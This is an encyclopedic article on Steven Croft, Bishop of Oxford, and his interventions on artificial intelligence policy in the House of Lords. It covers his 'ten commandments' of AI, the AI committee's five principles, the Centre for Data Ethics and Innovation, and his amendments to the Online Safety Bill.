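# Steven Croft, Bishop of Oxford, on artificial intelligence in the House of Lords, 2018–2024

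## Croft's place in the Lords and the means of questioning ministers

Steven Croft is a Church of England bishop who, as Bishop of Oxford, sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Between 2018 and 2024 he repeatedly pressed ministers about artificial intelligence (AI). He urged them to adopt an ethical code for AI, impose binding rules on technology companies, and let ethics and public debate guide policy on the most advanced systems. Croft held no ministerial post and took no party whip. His influence on government therefore depended on the ordinary procedures of the House and on the standing he had gained through a Lords select committee on AI and the government's advisory centre on data ethics.

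### A bishop on the AI committee

Bishops have sat in Parliament since the Middle Ages, when the Crown summoned them as landholders and counsellors. The Church of England is the established church in England, and 26 of its archbishops and bishops, known as the Lords Spiritual, sit in the Lords because of their office. They can speak, ask questions, table amendments and vote as other members do. They also have dioceses to run, and Croft once apologised to the House after business in Oxford made him miss a debate on amendments in his name.

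Croft began working on AI in Parliament in the summer of 2017, when he joined the new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. "I wanted there to be a voice of the Church in this," he said in the Church Times' *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (2017). He hoped to explore job losses from automation, control over personal data, the use of AI to target voters, and autonomous weapons. He thought politicians, absorbed by Brexit, were not really focused on these issues.

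The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI, according to the committee's *AI in the UK* (2018). Its 13 members, under the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses. The work changed what worried Croft. In a November 2018 speech to the Lords, printed in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate* (2018), he said that he lost sleep over conscious machines and killer robots at the start, but by the end he usually pictured AI as a virtual supermarket loyalty card, silently collecting data.

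UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Oxford* lists him as a member of the committee from 29 June 2017 to 13 March 2018. The committee ordered its report for printing on the day his membership ended, and the report was published on 16 April. Special inquiry committees like this one cease to exist once they have reported, so nobody was left with the job of pressing ministers on its recommendations, which included a cross-sector ethical code built on five principles (the AI code).

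The Lords returned to the subject once, through the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other Lords committees. The committee held three evidence sessions on the morning of 14 October 2020. Its report, *Follow-up to the recommendations of the Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), lists Croft among five former members of the Artificial Intelligence Committee who joined for the sessions.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

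By then Croft also had a role advising the government. On 20 November 2018 ministers named the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a new advisory body on data and AI. Lord Ashton of Hyde, a minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), repeated the announcement in the Lords the next day and added that Croft would be a member. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), which reproduces the exchange from Hansard, the official record of debates, lists the centre's two objectives as advising government on policy and regulation and helping industry develop good practice. The centre's first two projects were on micro-targeting (tailoring messages to individuals) and bias in algorithms.

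The centre had £9 million over three years. Ashton told peers that ministers had deliberately made it advisory, and that as far as he knew it could not compel anyone to hand over information. The Secretary of State would agree its work plan but have no say over its conclusions, and the government would be expected to reply to its advice within six months. Ashton said ministers intended to put the centre on a statutory footing later. They expected board members to give two to three days a month, which is a lot of time for a serving bishop.

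Croft later described himself as a founding board member "for three years". This fits his declarations of interests, which show that he was still a board member on 18 May 2021 and a former one by 4 April 2022. His term therefore probably ended around November 2021. The board lasted until September 2023.

Members of the Lords must declare any interest that a reasonable person might think could influence what they say in Parliament. Croft clearly had such an interest in the CDEI. He sat on its board, and the department he was questioning funded it, so listeners needed to know this to judge his argument when he promoted its work. He did so in February 2020, when he urged ministers to work with the CDEI on principles for the public sector, and in September 2020, when he based a question on one of its publications.

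The declaration also helped him. Baroness Barran, who answered for DCMS for much of this period, thanked him for his work at the centre before turning to his questions. The appointment did not make him noticeably gentler. In October 2019, speaking explicitly as a board member, he expressed regret at the government's delay over age checks for online pornography.

### What each procedure can get from a minister

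An oral question gives a member the most control over the subject. The member tables it in advance, a minister must answer it in the chamber, and the member then puts one supplementary question before others join in. In an oral question tabled for 9 September 2020, Croft asked what assessment ministers had made of the benefits and risks of using AI against Covid-19 (full text in Parallel Parliament, 2020).

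Barran described benefits such as identifying candidate drugs. On the risks, she said only that an independent council advised the government on how to mitigate them. Croft used his supplementary question to ask whether a long-delayed response on online harms would appear that month. She said it would appear "shortly", and peers were discussing it in the chamber in mid-December. Seven other members then asked about subjects from vaccine data to European regulation until the Deputy Speaker announced that time was up, and Croft had no second chance to ask about the risks.

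Any member may also ask a supplementary to someone else's question without notice, and the minister has to respond on the spot from a prepared brief. The answer usually restates existing policy, but sometimes it is a usefully plain refusal. In April 2022 Croft asked Baroness Williams of Trafford, a Home Office minister, whether it was time to slow the spread of police facial recognition. "I do not think we need to slow it down—quite the contrary," she replied, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about facial recognition technology (FRT)* (2022) records. Two days later he asked Lord Callanan whether a promised employment bill would make employers consult staff about AI surveillance. Callanan recognised the concern but said he could not commit to specific measures in future legislation.

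Written questions suit points of detail. Officials draft the reply, so it can contain facts that a minister would not have to hand in the chamber. The member can also hold the department to its wording. In September 2022 Croft quoted a defence policy paper's statement that real-time human supervision of weapon systems might be an "inappropriate constraint" on performance. He asked when supervision would be such a constraint, and whether a human would still supervise any decision to take a life. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023) includes the question. But nobody can interrupt a written answer. In October 2023 Croft sent two questions about the CDEI, one on the status of its board and one on the centre's future. Viscount Camrose, a science minister, answered both with the same paragraph.

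A debate allows a member to make a sustained argument, which is mostly what Croft wanted to do. The reply is less thorough, however, because one minister closes the debate and chooses which of the many speakers' points to answer. A take-note debate does not bind the government, and members do not vote in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber. Debates on committee reports can also come late. Peers debated the AI committee's report seven months after publication, and debated the follow-up in Grand Committee on 25 May 2022, nineteen months after the Liaison Committee took its evidence.

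Select committees can question ministers for longer and pursue a point further than the chamber's timetable allows, but their recommendations still do not bind ministers. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) lists two ministers as witnesses in the last session on 14 October 2020, Amanda Solloway for science and Caroline Dinenage for digital policy. Croft was in an odd position in the session before it, because he sat with the questioners and one of the witnesses was Roger Taylor, his own chair at the CDEI.

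An amendment to a bill is the only one of these procedures that can change the law. The minister has to accept it, offer an alternative, or risk losing a vote. Croft put his name to several amendments to the Online Safety Bill in 2023.

### The NHS data exchange of July 2018

On 5 July 2018, Baroness Thornton asked how the government would give National Health Service (NHS) patients equitable access to AI, genomic medicine, new drugs and innovative treatments. Croft used a supplementary question to remind the House that the question "also asked about artificial intelligence". He asked what ministers were doing to standardise records and move them between NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and whether ministers were taking steps to ensure "the ethical release of data for research purposes".

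The minister, Lord O'Shaughnessy, spoke for the health department. On the first point, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks Government about use and handling of NHS data*, he said the department had just announced the first local health and care records, covering around 40% of the population, so that one part of the NHS could see what another held about a patient. On the second, he agreed that the ethics mattered and said the government was working with the new data ethics centre on a code of conduct for the use of AI in the NHS, which it would publish later that year.

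Croft's question was only three sentences long, but it put a figure and a promise with a date on the record. However, O'Shaughnessy was describing plans the department already had, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the question changed them. He also answered a slightly different point from the one Croft had raised, since a code on the proper use of AI need not settle when, or on what terms, the NHS may release patients' data to researchers. Croft could not reply to point this out. The centre on which the minister relied did not yet have a board, which Croft had joined by four months later.

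### Croft's interventions from 2018 to 2024

The table lists Croft's interventions on AI in the chamber, in Grand Committee and in writing. It draws on Church in Parliament, Parallel Parliament's *20 Lord Bishop of Oxford debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture*, and related pages on both sites. Speeches on the Online Safety Bill are included only where Croft mentioned AI by name. Both sites are selective, so the totals are minimums. The last column gives a department instead of a name where that is clearer, and a dash for debates on the King's Speech, because they cover the government's whole programme.

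| Date | Form | Subject | Minister or department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2018 | Supplementary question | NHS data and AI | Lord O'Shaughnessy |
| 19 November 2018 | Speech, take-note debate | Report of the AI committee | Lord Henley |
| 12 February 2020 | Speech, short debate | Algorithms in public-sector decisions | Baroness Barran |
| 9 September 2020 | Oral question, with supplementary | AI and Covid-19 | Baroness Barran |
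| 4 April 2022 | Supplementary question | Police facial recognition | Baroness Williams of Trafford |
| 6 April 2022 | Supplementary question | AI surveillance at work | Lord Callanan |
| 25 May 2022 | Speech, Grand Committee | Liaison Committee's follow-up report | DCMS |
| 5 September 2022 | Written question | Human supervision of weapons | Ministry of Defence |
| 1 February 2023 | Speech, second reading | Online Safety Bill, with a warning about ChatGPT | DCMS |
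| 19 April 2023 | Speech, committee stage | Online Safety Bill: its purposes and the pace of AI | DCMS |
| 6 July 2023 | Speech, report stage | Online Safety Bill: future-proofing against generative AI | DCMS |
| 10 July 2023 | Speech, report stage | Online Safety Bill: harm from design, including AI | DCMS |
| 24 July 2023 | Speech, take-note debate | Advanced AI | Viscount Camrose |
| 17 October 2023 | Two written questions | The CDEI and its board | Viscount Camrose |
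| 13 November 2023 | Speech, King's Speech debate | AI and the climate | — |
| 19 July 2024 | Speech, King's Speech debate | Technology, work, data and children | — |

Ten of the sixteen entries in the table are speeches, four of them on the Online Safety Bill. Three are supplementaries to other members' questions, and two are dates on which Croft received written answers. The remaining entry is the only oral question he tabled on AI in the period. The table leaves out a few borderline interventions, including a 2021 supplementary on social media algorithms and a written question about access to pupil data, which was answered in April 2024 and did not mention AI.

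Croft relied on speeches, the form that obliges ministers to say least. They suited his purpose because he was trying to change how the government thought about AI, and a supplementary question leaves little room for that. But ministers could easily thank him for a speech without addressing its arguments.

The last column shows that ministers from at least six departments dealt with these interventions, each answering for one department's share of the subject, such as patient records, policing, employment law or weapons. This was a further difficulty for Croft, whose central request was for principles that would apply across all of these areas. For most of these years, no single minister was responsible for such principles.

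Other bishops also spoke on AI, and one of their speeches is easily misattributed to Croft. The Bishop of Worcester gave it on 22 March 2024, when the Lords debated the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. This private member's bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had served with Croft on the AI committee, would have created an AI authority. In the speech, printed in Church in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), Worcester supported the bill's ambitions, called the voluntary code behind the government's approach "surely inadequate", and asked for legal powers and financial penalties to back up its principles.

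## The proposed AI code and its five principles

The shared principles that Croft pressed ministers to adopt began as his own list. In January 2018, while the AI committee was still reviewing its evidence, he wrote in *Tough questions for technology*, an article for the Church Times, that codes of good practice on AI "need to be universal". He also called for global restraint on AI weapons, and warned that automation would do the most harm in poor communities still adjusting to the loss of mining and manufacturing.

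### From ten commandments to five principles

Within six weeks he had turned these concerns into a list. On 27 February 2018 he chaired a debate on trust, ethics and cybersecurity at a policy seminar in London, and then presented what he called "the Ten Commandments of AI", according to a trade press report quoted in Currier's (2018) *Top priest shares ‘The Ten Commandments of A.I.’ for ethical computing*. Two weeks later, on 13 March, the AI committee sent its report, which contained five principles, to the printer.

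The table pairs the ten commandments, taken from Christian Today's *Bishop issues '10 commandments of Artificial Intelligence'*, with the principles in the committee's report of 16 April. Both lists are slightly shortened.

| No. | Croft's commandment | Counterpart in the AI code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design AI for all, to benefit humanity | Principle 1: develop AI for the common good and benefit of humanity |
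| 2 | Transparency and fairness, with AI "well signposted" | Principle 2: intelligibility and fairness |
| 3 | No use of AI to "transgress" people's data rights and privacy | Principle 3: no use of AI to "diminish" people's data rights or privacy |
| 4 | Apply AI to reduce inequality of wealth, health and opportunity | None |
| 5 | No use of AI for crime, or to subvert democracy, truth or courtesy in public discourse | None, though principle 5 mentions deception |
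| 6 | AI should mainly augment human labour and creativity, not replace them | None |
| 7 | A right to education adequate for flourishing in a digital world | Principle 4: a right to education for flourishing alongside AI |
| 8 | Never develop or deploy AI without considering the ethical consequences | None |
| 9 | No autonomous power to hurt or destroy | Principle 5: no autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings |
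| 10 | Governments should direct the best AI research at humanity's most urgent problems | None |

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence drew all five of its principles from Croft's ten commandments, with small changes of wording, some of which matter. It probably changed "transparency" to "intelligibility" because it had concluded that full technical transparency was difficult, and perhaps impossible, for some kinds of AI, and that an explanation of a decision would usually help citizens more.

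The addition of "deceive" kept only part of Croft's fifth commandment. His original rule covered people who use AI to spread falsehoods, while the new wording covers only an AI system with the autonomous power to deceive. Croft still read it broadly in his commentary on publication day, *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2018), citing covert attempts to manipulate public opinion as an example.

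The rule on human labour was the least original of the ten, since IBM had announced a very similar principle in January 2017. It would also have fitted poorly in a report that predicted the loss of many jobs. Two other omitted commandments are partly reflected elsewhere. The committee wanted organisations to consider setting up ethical advisory boards, and Croft said in his commentary on the first principle that it would be a tragedy if AI's main fruits were better computer graphics and quicker ways to order takeaway pizza. Less remains of the commandment on inequality, although it would have required the most from governments and companies.

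Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee, said in a Lords debate in June 2026 that Croft had proposed the five principles the committee adopted (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI*). The overlap between the lists supports this. Croft has given the committee more of the credit, writing in 2018 that it had shaped the principles after listening to its witnesses and saying in 2022 that it had "wisely whittled down" the original ten. Both accounts can be true if Croft supplied the draft and his colleagues shortened it.

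### How the code was meant to work

The principles were a starting point for a full code, which the committee wanted the CDEI to draw up "with a degree of urgency". The AI Council, an industry body that ministers were then setting up, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for data science and AI, would help. The code would include worked examples, variations for particular sectors, and checklists for the people who design and use AI. Companies and public bodies would sign up voluntarily. An outside organisation, perhaps the CDEI, would check that they kept to the code and could withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases. The committee did not want the code to be statutory at first, but thought it could later form the basis for legislation.

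Some of the committee's witnesses had doubted that a voluntary scheme could work. The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch argued that people did not agree on what was acceptable, so only law would work. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia struggled to say how the company made sure its staff followed its ethical principles. But the investor Eileen Burbidge expected customers to favour companies that could show they took ethics seriously. The seal of approval relied on Burbidge's argument, because its only penalty was loss of reputation.

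Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. In the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), published in June, they said that "high level themes" were emerging around ethical AI, many of them not new, and that the CDEI would identify what measures were needed. They agreed much more readily that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate, a point on which the committee had not asked them to act.

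### "Not necessarily to regulate": November 2018

Croft sought a clearer answer from the government when the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, saying it would be good to see it affirm the five principles "this afternoon". Witnesses had wanted a stronger role for government and civil society, "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice", as Church in Parliament records. He also called education the only antidote the committee had found to AI's uneven effects on work.

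Lord Henley, a business minister, noted that Clement-Jones had set out "five suggested principles" but did not affirm them. He organised his reply around the four main recommendations of a separate independent review that the government had commissioned. On ethics, he named Croft among those who had raised it and pointed to the CDEI. He then recalled that in the early days of the motor car, governments had required a man with a red flag to walk in front, but dropped the rule after finding that it impeded the industry. The full speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

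The red flag comparison was a poor answer to Croft, who had not proposed any such restriction. Affirming the five principles would have been easy and would not have bound the government to anything. Ministers may have been reluctant because the fifth principle touched on weapons. On the call for an inquiry into autonomous weapons, Henley said that the government continued to "engage" and that he would not want to go much further.

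### The OECD principles and public-sector algorithms

By the time Croft returned to the subject, ministers had endorsed a set of principles, though not his. In May 2019 the UK signed up to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Croft summarised them in a short debate on public-sector algorithms on 12 February 2020, printed in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020):

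- AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Its design should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity.
- It should be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results.
- It should be robust, secure and safe.
- Those who develop, deploy or operate it should be accountable for its working properly.

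The committee's five principles overlap only partly with the OECD's list, although Clement-Jones said in 2026 that they had found their way "in substance" into that list and that of the G20 group of large economies. The common good and intelligibility clearly appear in the OECD list, and privacy falls within human rights. But the list contains no right to education and no ban on autonomous power to harm, and it includes robustness and accountability, which are not among the committee's five. Several companies had also published similar principles before the committee reported, so a resemblance does not show who borrowed from whom.

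Croft seemed happy to use the OECD principles in place of the committee's. He told peers that the CDEI had informally adopted them and had used them to analyse online targeting, and he thought they should become the reference point "in every piece of work". They gave him a stronger basis for pressing the government, which had already signed the international text but had sidestepped the committee's recommendation.

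In 2018 Croft had wanted encouragement and benchmarks, but he now spoke of an "urgent need for creative regulation" and said that parts of the public sector had the feel of the wild west. He thought the uses of algorithms were too varied for a single regulator but too important to leave unregulated. He therefore wanted each field, such as policing, social work or recruitment, to combine the five OECD principles with its existing code of ethics, and the results to be turned into "effective regulation, standards and codes of practice".

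Baroness Barran replied that the government's data ethics framework already included a number of such principles and that officials were refreshing it. The framework, which was guidance for public servants who work with data, had grown out of a document that ministers launched in 2016. The AI committee had cited that document's slow progress as a reason to be sceptical of government codes. Barran addressed the half of Croft's request that concerned principles, but in the part of her reply that dealt with his speech she did not say who would hold a public body to them.

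### Questioning ministers in October 2020

On 14 October 2020, Croft joined the Liaison Committee's follow-up session and asked ministers how important ethical development was to the government's approach to AI. He then asked whether slow progress on online harms was damaging public confidence in the government's commitment to it. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, said that the government took its responsibility "incredibly seriously" and described the data ethics framework, which by then rested on transparency, accountability and fairness. Most of her answer was about online harms. She expected to have legislation ready at the beginning of 2021, which Croft called "hugely encouraging".

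Lord Hollick asked whether a framework for ethical AI should have a statutory footing. Dinenage said that existing legal instruments, such as data protection and equality law, were "sufficient for now". Clement-Jones asked which areas might need regulating first. Lorna Gratton, a senior official, had no specific thoughts and said that each sector's regulator should decide what was needed. Clement-Jones also asked about compliance with the data ethics framework and the guidelines on buying AI. Gratton replied, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript, that "it remains to be seen what level of compliance we get".

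In its report that December, the committee told the government to move from deciding what the ethics are to working out how to instil them, according to UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020).

### Policy against each principle: May 2022

Peers debated that report in Grand Committee on 25 May 2022, seventeen months after its publication. They met in the Moses Room, which prompted Croft to joke about his ten commandments. He said the five that remained were "not perfect, in hindsight", but he used them to judge government policy. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022) prints the speech.

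On the common good, he said that government, not big technology companies, must lead, and that a fair distribution of AI's wealth "simply will not happen without national and international regulation and investment". This was a marked shift from the earlier position, "not necessarily to regulate". He found intelligibility and fairness much easier to state than to practise, now that algorithms could influence sentencing, loans, exam results and the care of children. He accepted that each field needed its own approach, but said the country still lacked a robust body to co-ordinate them. On data rights, he welcomed the Online Safety Bill and thought society remained careless with its data.

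He judged the government weakest on education. He wanted much more investment in teaching the public what AI is and where it is used, and help for parents and for workers who did not know their rights. He also called autonomous weapons major unfinished business and said the time had come for a United Nations treaty to limit "killer robots of all kinds".

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for DCMS, said the government would publish a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI governance "later this year". It was also considering whether AI needed "a set of cross-cutting principles", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022). The committee had proposed such a set four years earlier.

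His answer on education largely missed Croft's point. He listed 2,500 places on postgraduate conversion courses, 2,000 further scholarships and 1,000 more PhD places, all for specialists. He agreed that the public needed to understand AI better, but his reason was that this would be critical to driving its adoption. Croft wanted people to understand AI so that they could live well with it and, in some cases, object to it.

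On weapons, Parkinson said that countries had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous systems. He said the UK would work through the UN's convention on conventional weapons to build norms for their use, but he did not commit to a treaty. By Croft's account, the UK was partly responsible for the disagreement over definitions, since he had complained in 2018 that British definitions were out of step with the rest of the world. Parkinson promised a defence policy with an updated position that summer, and Croft challenged its wording on human supervision in his written question in September.

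The Lords later set up a separate committee on AI in weapon systems, which titled its report *Proceed with Caution*. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee heard that the Ministry of Defence lacked capability in software and data, on which military AI depends.

### What survived in the 2023 White Paper

The March 2023 White Paper set out five principles of its own, listed in *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by a House of Commons committee. Under these principles, AI should be safe, secure and robust. It should be fair, and it should be as transparent and explainable as the setting requires. Someone should govern it and be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge its decisions and obtain redress.

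The White Paper's list of principles looks much more like the OECD's than the committee's. Only the committee's second principle, intelligibility and fairness, clearly survived, and the government split it into two. The White Paper's safety principle overlaps with the committee's ban on autonomous power to hurt or destroy, but it sets a standard for how systems should perform rather than an outright ban. Data rights are not a separate principle, although data protection law already covers many of them. The White Paper's list leaves out the common good and the right to education.

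The pattern follows from the government's plan for existing regulators to apply its principles. A regulator can assess whether a particular system is safe, fair or explicable. The other two principles required action from government itself, and a regulator cannot easily assess whether AI as a whole serves the common good or whether the Department for Education has taught people enough about it.

The oldest objection to the AI code is that general principles bind nobody. Croft never really disputed this. In a talk to a parliamentary group in May 2021, he said the myths about AI included the ideas that "the ethics is done when the rhetoric is right" and that ethics can be adequate without independent scrutiny (Diocese of Oxford, *Five key questions for public policy on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Since at least 2020, his answer had been that each sector must turn the principles into rules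 and codes that fit its work.

The record partly supports him. The Commons committee found that regulators had begun to translate the White Paper's principles into action in their sectors, roughly as he had described. But a sector code binds people only if somebody can enforce it. A Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, called for some regulators to receive powers to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The Commons committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate. Lynch's objection of 2018 therefore still applies, now to the sector codes. Croft also did not discuss the risk that principles with no regulator to adopt them, including the one he thought ministers had most neglected, could be dropped.

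### The call-centre forecast

Croft raised one of the concerns behind the code in November 2018, when he told the Lords about the Dearne Valley, a former coalfield in his old diocese of Sheffield where warehouses and call centres had replaced the pits. He predicted "immense disruption" there within a decade.

In June 2026 he said that call centres and warehouses were among the workplaces "seeing vast reductions in the workforce", but gave no figures. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said that AI might be changing hiring patterns in some occupations, but that the trends were complex and had no single cause. A new government unit was tracking them.

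The exchange did not settle whether Croft's forecast, which runs to 2028, was coming true. Croft asserted a steep fall without measuring it, and Lloyd's cautious summary was about hiring in general, not call centres or the former coalfields.

### Knowing when one is dealing with a machine

The AI committee's report opens with an imagined day in the near future. The narrator rings the bank and orders a new card with help from "Sarah" before realising that Sarah is software. Croft used a similar example in his commentary on the second principle, asking readers to suppose they could no longer tell whether a call from the bank came from a person.

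His second commandment had dealt with this by requiring AI to be "well signposted". The committee left those words out of its principle and recommended instead that industry set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them. Croft returned to the stronger demand in his November 2018 speech, saying, "We always need to know when we are interacting with machines". The government had already said that it would leave businesses to decide whether and how to tell their customers. Data protection law gave people a right to know about some fully automated decisions, but that right might not cover an automated voice on the telephone, which might not be making a decision.

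Croft raised the issue again on 7 July 2025, during questions on AI and the news media. By then he was worried about machines that impersonate human reporters. He asked whether the government had a view on watermarking, which marks AI-generated material so that people can tell where it came from, and whether it would legislate for this in its forthcoming AI bill. He mentioned that Nick Clegg, the former Deputy Prime Minister, was sceptical of the idea in that day's Times and that Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor, commended it.

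Watermarking would meet only part of the 2018 demand. It can help a reader who comes across a doubtful article or picture, but someone on the telephone to "Sarah" needs to be told at the start of the call. Baroness Twycross, the minister, did not address this distinction. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Bishop of Oxford debates*, she said she was hesitant to respond without having read the article, spoke briefly about accuracy and newspapers' revenue, and offered to write to Croft.

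## Binding rules for technology companies and the Online Safety Bill

Ministers could avoid the AI code because they had never promised one. But the government had published a White Paper on online harms in April 2019, so Croft could hold ministers to their promise to legislate on online safety. Once the bill reached the Lords, he also used it to ask for binding rules that would keep up with AI.

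### From the Covid-19 question to the draft bill

On 9 September 2020, Croft asked an oral question about AI and Covid-19, based on the *AI Barometer*, which the CDEI had published that June. He used his supplementary question to press Baroness Barran for the overdue response on online harms, which he said would open the way for "much-needed legislation". According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about ethics in technology* (2020), he reminded her that the Prime Minister had told the United Nations a year earlier that he wanted the UK to lead the world in ethical technology, and asked her to affirm the importance of balancing innovation with ethics and good governance. Barran agreed about ethics and pointed out that the UK had helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible development, but she gave no date for the response.

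On 16 December, Croft congratulated the government on its plans, which had come out that month. According to Church in Parliament, he told peers that the proposals were based on a simple ethical code: whatever is illegal or harmful offline should count as illegal or harmful online. He also asked when ministers would produce an overall digital strategy, since they had left fraud and some other matters out of the bill. Barran replied that they had left out fraud partly for speed and partly because it is not typically "user-generated content". This focus on what users post caused difficulty later, when chatbots began to write the content themselves.

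The government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. Croft sent written evidence for the Church of England to the joint committee of both Houses examining the draft. Parallel Parliament lists this evidence under 5 November 2021. The committee's report included a chapter on the design of online platforms. The committee concluded that tackling risky design works better than trying to take down individual pieces of content, and Croft made the same argument when the bill came to the Lords.

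### ChatGPT, washing machines and services "not yet imagined"

The Lords held their first general debate on the bill on 1 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Croft named ChatGPT and said that new AIs of this kind showed that technology has "no inherent precautionary principles", and that without systemic checks AI develops faster than society can respond. He did not yet ask for anything that would bring ChatGPT within the bill. His three specific complaints, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate*, were that ministers had removed a duty on companies to assess risks to adults; that they proposed to give the Secretary of State too much power over Ofcom, the communications regulator that would enforce the law; and that the bill did too little about disinformation.

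On 19 April, peers debated an amendment that would open the bill with seven stated purposes. Croft called the risks behind them "seven deadly dangers", which included poor design and new technologies that the bill did not cover. He said that nobody would tolerate aeroplanes, cars or washing machines built to standards that let them harm people, and that algorithms should be treated no differently. He accepted that there was no map for the future of technology, but thought that stated purposes would give Ofcom and ministers a compass.

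The washing machine became one of Croft's favourite comparisons. It is a good argument for testing a product before release, but it is less helpful in deciding what to test for, because engineers can agree on what counts as an electrical fault much more easily than peers can agree on what counts as harmful speech.

The minister replied that the bill's main purposes included giving "the highest levels of protection" to children. Croft quoted this back on 25 April and said it had encouraged him. In July the government tabled its own opening clause, which Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) describes as setting out the purpose and duties of the Act. Croft welcomed the clause for making safety by design the bill's aim. He had asked for such a clause, but many other peers had wanted one too, so the credit is not his alone.

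His speech on 25 April did not mention AI by name, but it contained the proposal that would have mattered most for chatbots. The bill covered particular types of service, and Croft had signed amendments to extend it to any internet service that met a test of use by children and enabled or promoted harm. He said they would bring in "any new kind of service not yet imagined". He declared an indirect interest because his eldest son had founded the games studio behind *Fall Guys*, and he argued for rules that would reach further into video games. The final Act kept the bill's narrower scope.

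On 6 July, the first day of report stage, peers debated a group of government amendments on AI and other new technology. Croft asked whether the minister was now content that the bill was sufficiently future-proofed, and whether Ofcom had enough power to assess risks and respond if generative AI developed again as it had over the past year. Four days later, Viscount Colville, who had backed earlier amendments to future-proof the bill, said the government had thought those amendments unnecessary.

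Lord Clement-Jones had identified a weak point just before Croft spoke, as Parallel Parliament shows. The government was clarifying that user-generated content could include material from bots, but Clement-Jones was worried about cases where the provider's own automated system generates the content and the user interacts with that system as if it were another user. He had virtual worlds in mind, but his description closely fits a chatbot.

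### Harm from functionality

The largest dispute was over functionality, meaning how a service's design affects its users, as distinct from the content it carries. Lord Russell of Liverpool illustrated it on 10 July with the example of a girl he called Milly. She accepts a search suggestion about weight loss, and the service then plays her a series of videos in which the women become thinner and thinner. It recommends more extreme accounts and sends notifications to bring her back. No single video meets the bill's threshold for the most harmful content, but the service's design produces a sequence that is harmful.

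Croft supported a group of amendments led by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and prominent campaigner for children's safety online, and had signed several of them. Amendment 35 would make companies assess "features, functionalities or behaviours" that are harmful to children. Amendment 281F listed harms that can arise without harmful content, such as compulsive reward loops and live location sharing. Its last item covered new harms from AI and machine-generated environments. In his speech, which appears in Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), Croft asked peers to imagine a child of eight, 12 or 15 facing five forces: advertising, constant access, addiction, algorithms and artificial intelligence.

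After many meetings with ministers and officials, Kidron expected them to argue that the bill's risk assessments already covered features, and that the law could not simply call a feature harmful because features, unlike pieces of content, may be good or bad. Her answer, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2023), was that the amendments would not ban anything. Location tracking is useful in a map but dangerous when it shows a predator where a child is, so she argued that a company should have to make the feature suitable for its users' ages.

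Peers passed Amendment 35 by 240 votes to 168, defeating the government. Croft voted for it with the Bishops of Chichester and Gloucester, according to UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023). Five Conservatives rebelled and voted for it. Lord Holmes, Croft's former colleague on the AI committee, voted with the government.

The Commons rejected the Lords' wording in September and offered a substitute, which the Lords accepted on 19 September. Lord Parkinson, the minister, thanked Croft and four other peers for their "hard work to find an acceptable way forward", as Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments and Reasons* (2023) records. The bill became law on 26 October 2023.

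The substitute included much of what Croft's side wanted. Under section 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company must assess how far the design of its service, "in particular its functionalities", affects the risk of harm to children. The section does not mention AI, but its examples include functions that let adults search for or contact children, and videos that play automatically. The Lords had voted to treat some functions as harmful in themselves, alongside harmful content, whereas the Act treats functions as factors that raise or lower risk. The risk profiles that companies must take into account still concern harm from content.

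The Commons also removed two related Lords amendments that would have required companies to reduce harm from functionality and protect children from it. The reason given in UK Parliament's published list of motions was that the bill already made "sufficient provision" for this. Croft and his allies therefore secured an explicit duty for companies to look for dangerous design, but had to rely on more general duties to make them address it.

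### Free expression, misinformation and the burden on services

Croft had tried to answer the free speech objection in February, when he asked how merely assessing a risk could threaten freedom of speech. The question was reasonable, because an assessment removes nothing, but a company that has written down a risk may take down lawful material to protect itself. Critics, some of them Christians, feared roughly this. The Christian Institute's *Online Safety Bill passed by Parliament* says the campaign group had seen rules on "legal but harmful" material as a threat to Christians' freedom of speech and had welcomed the government's decision to drop them.

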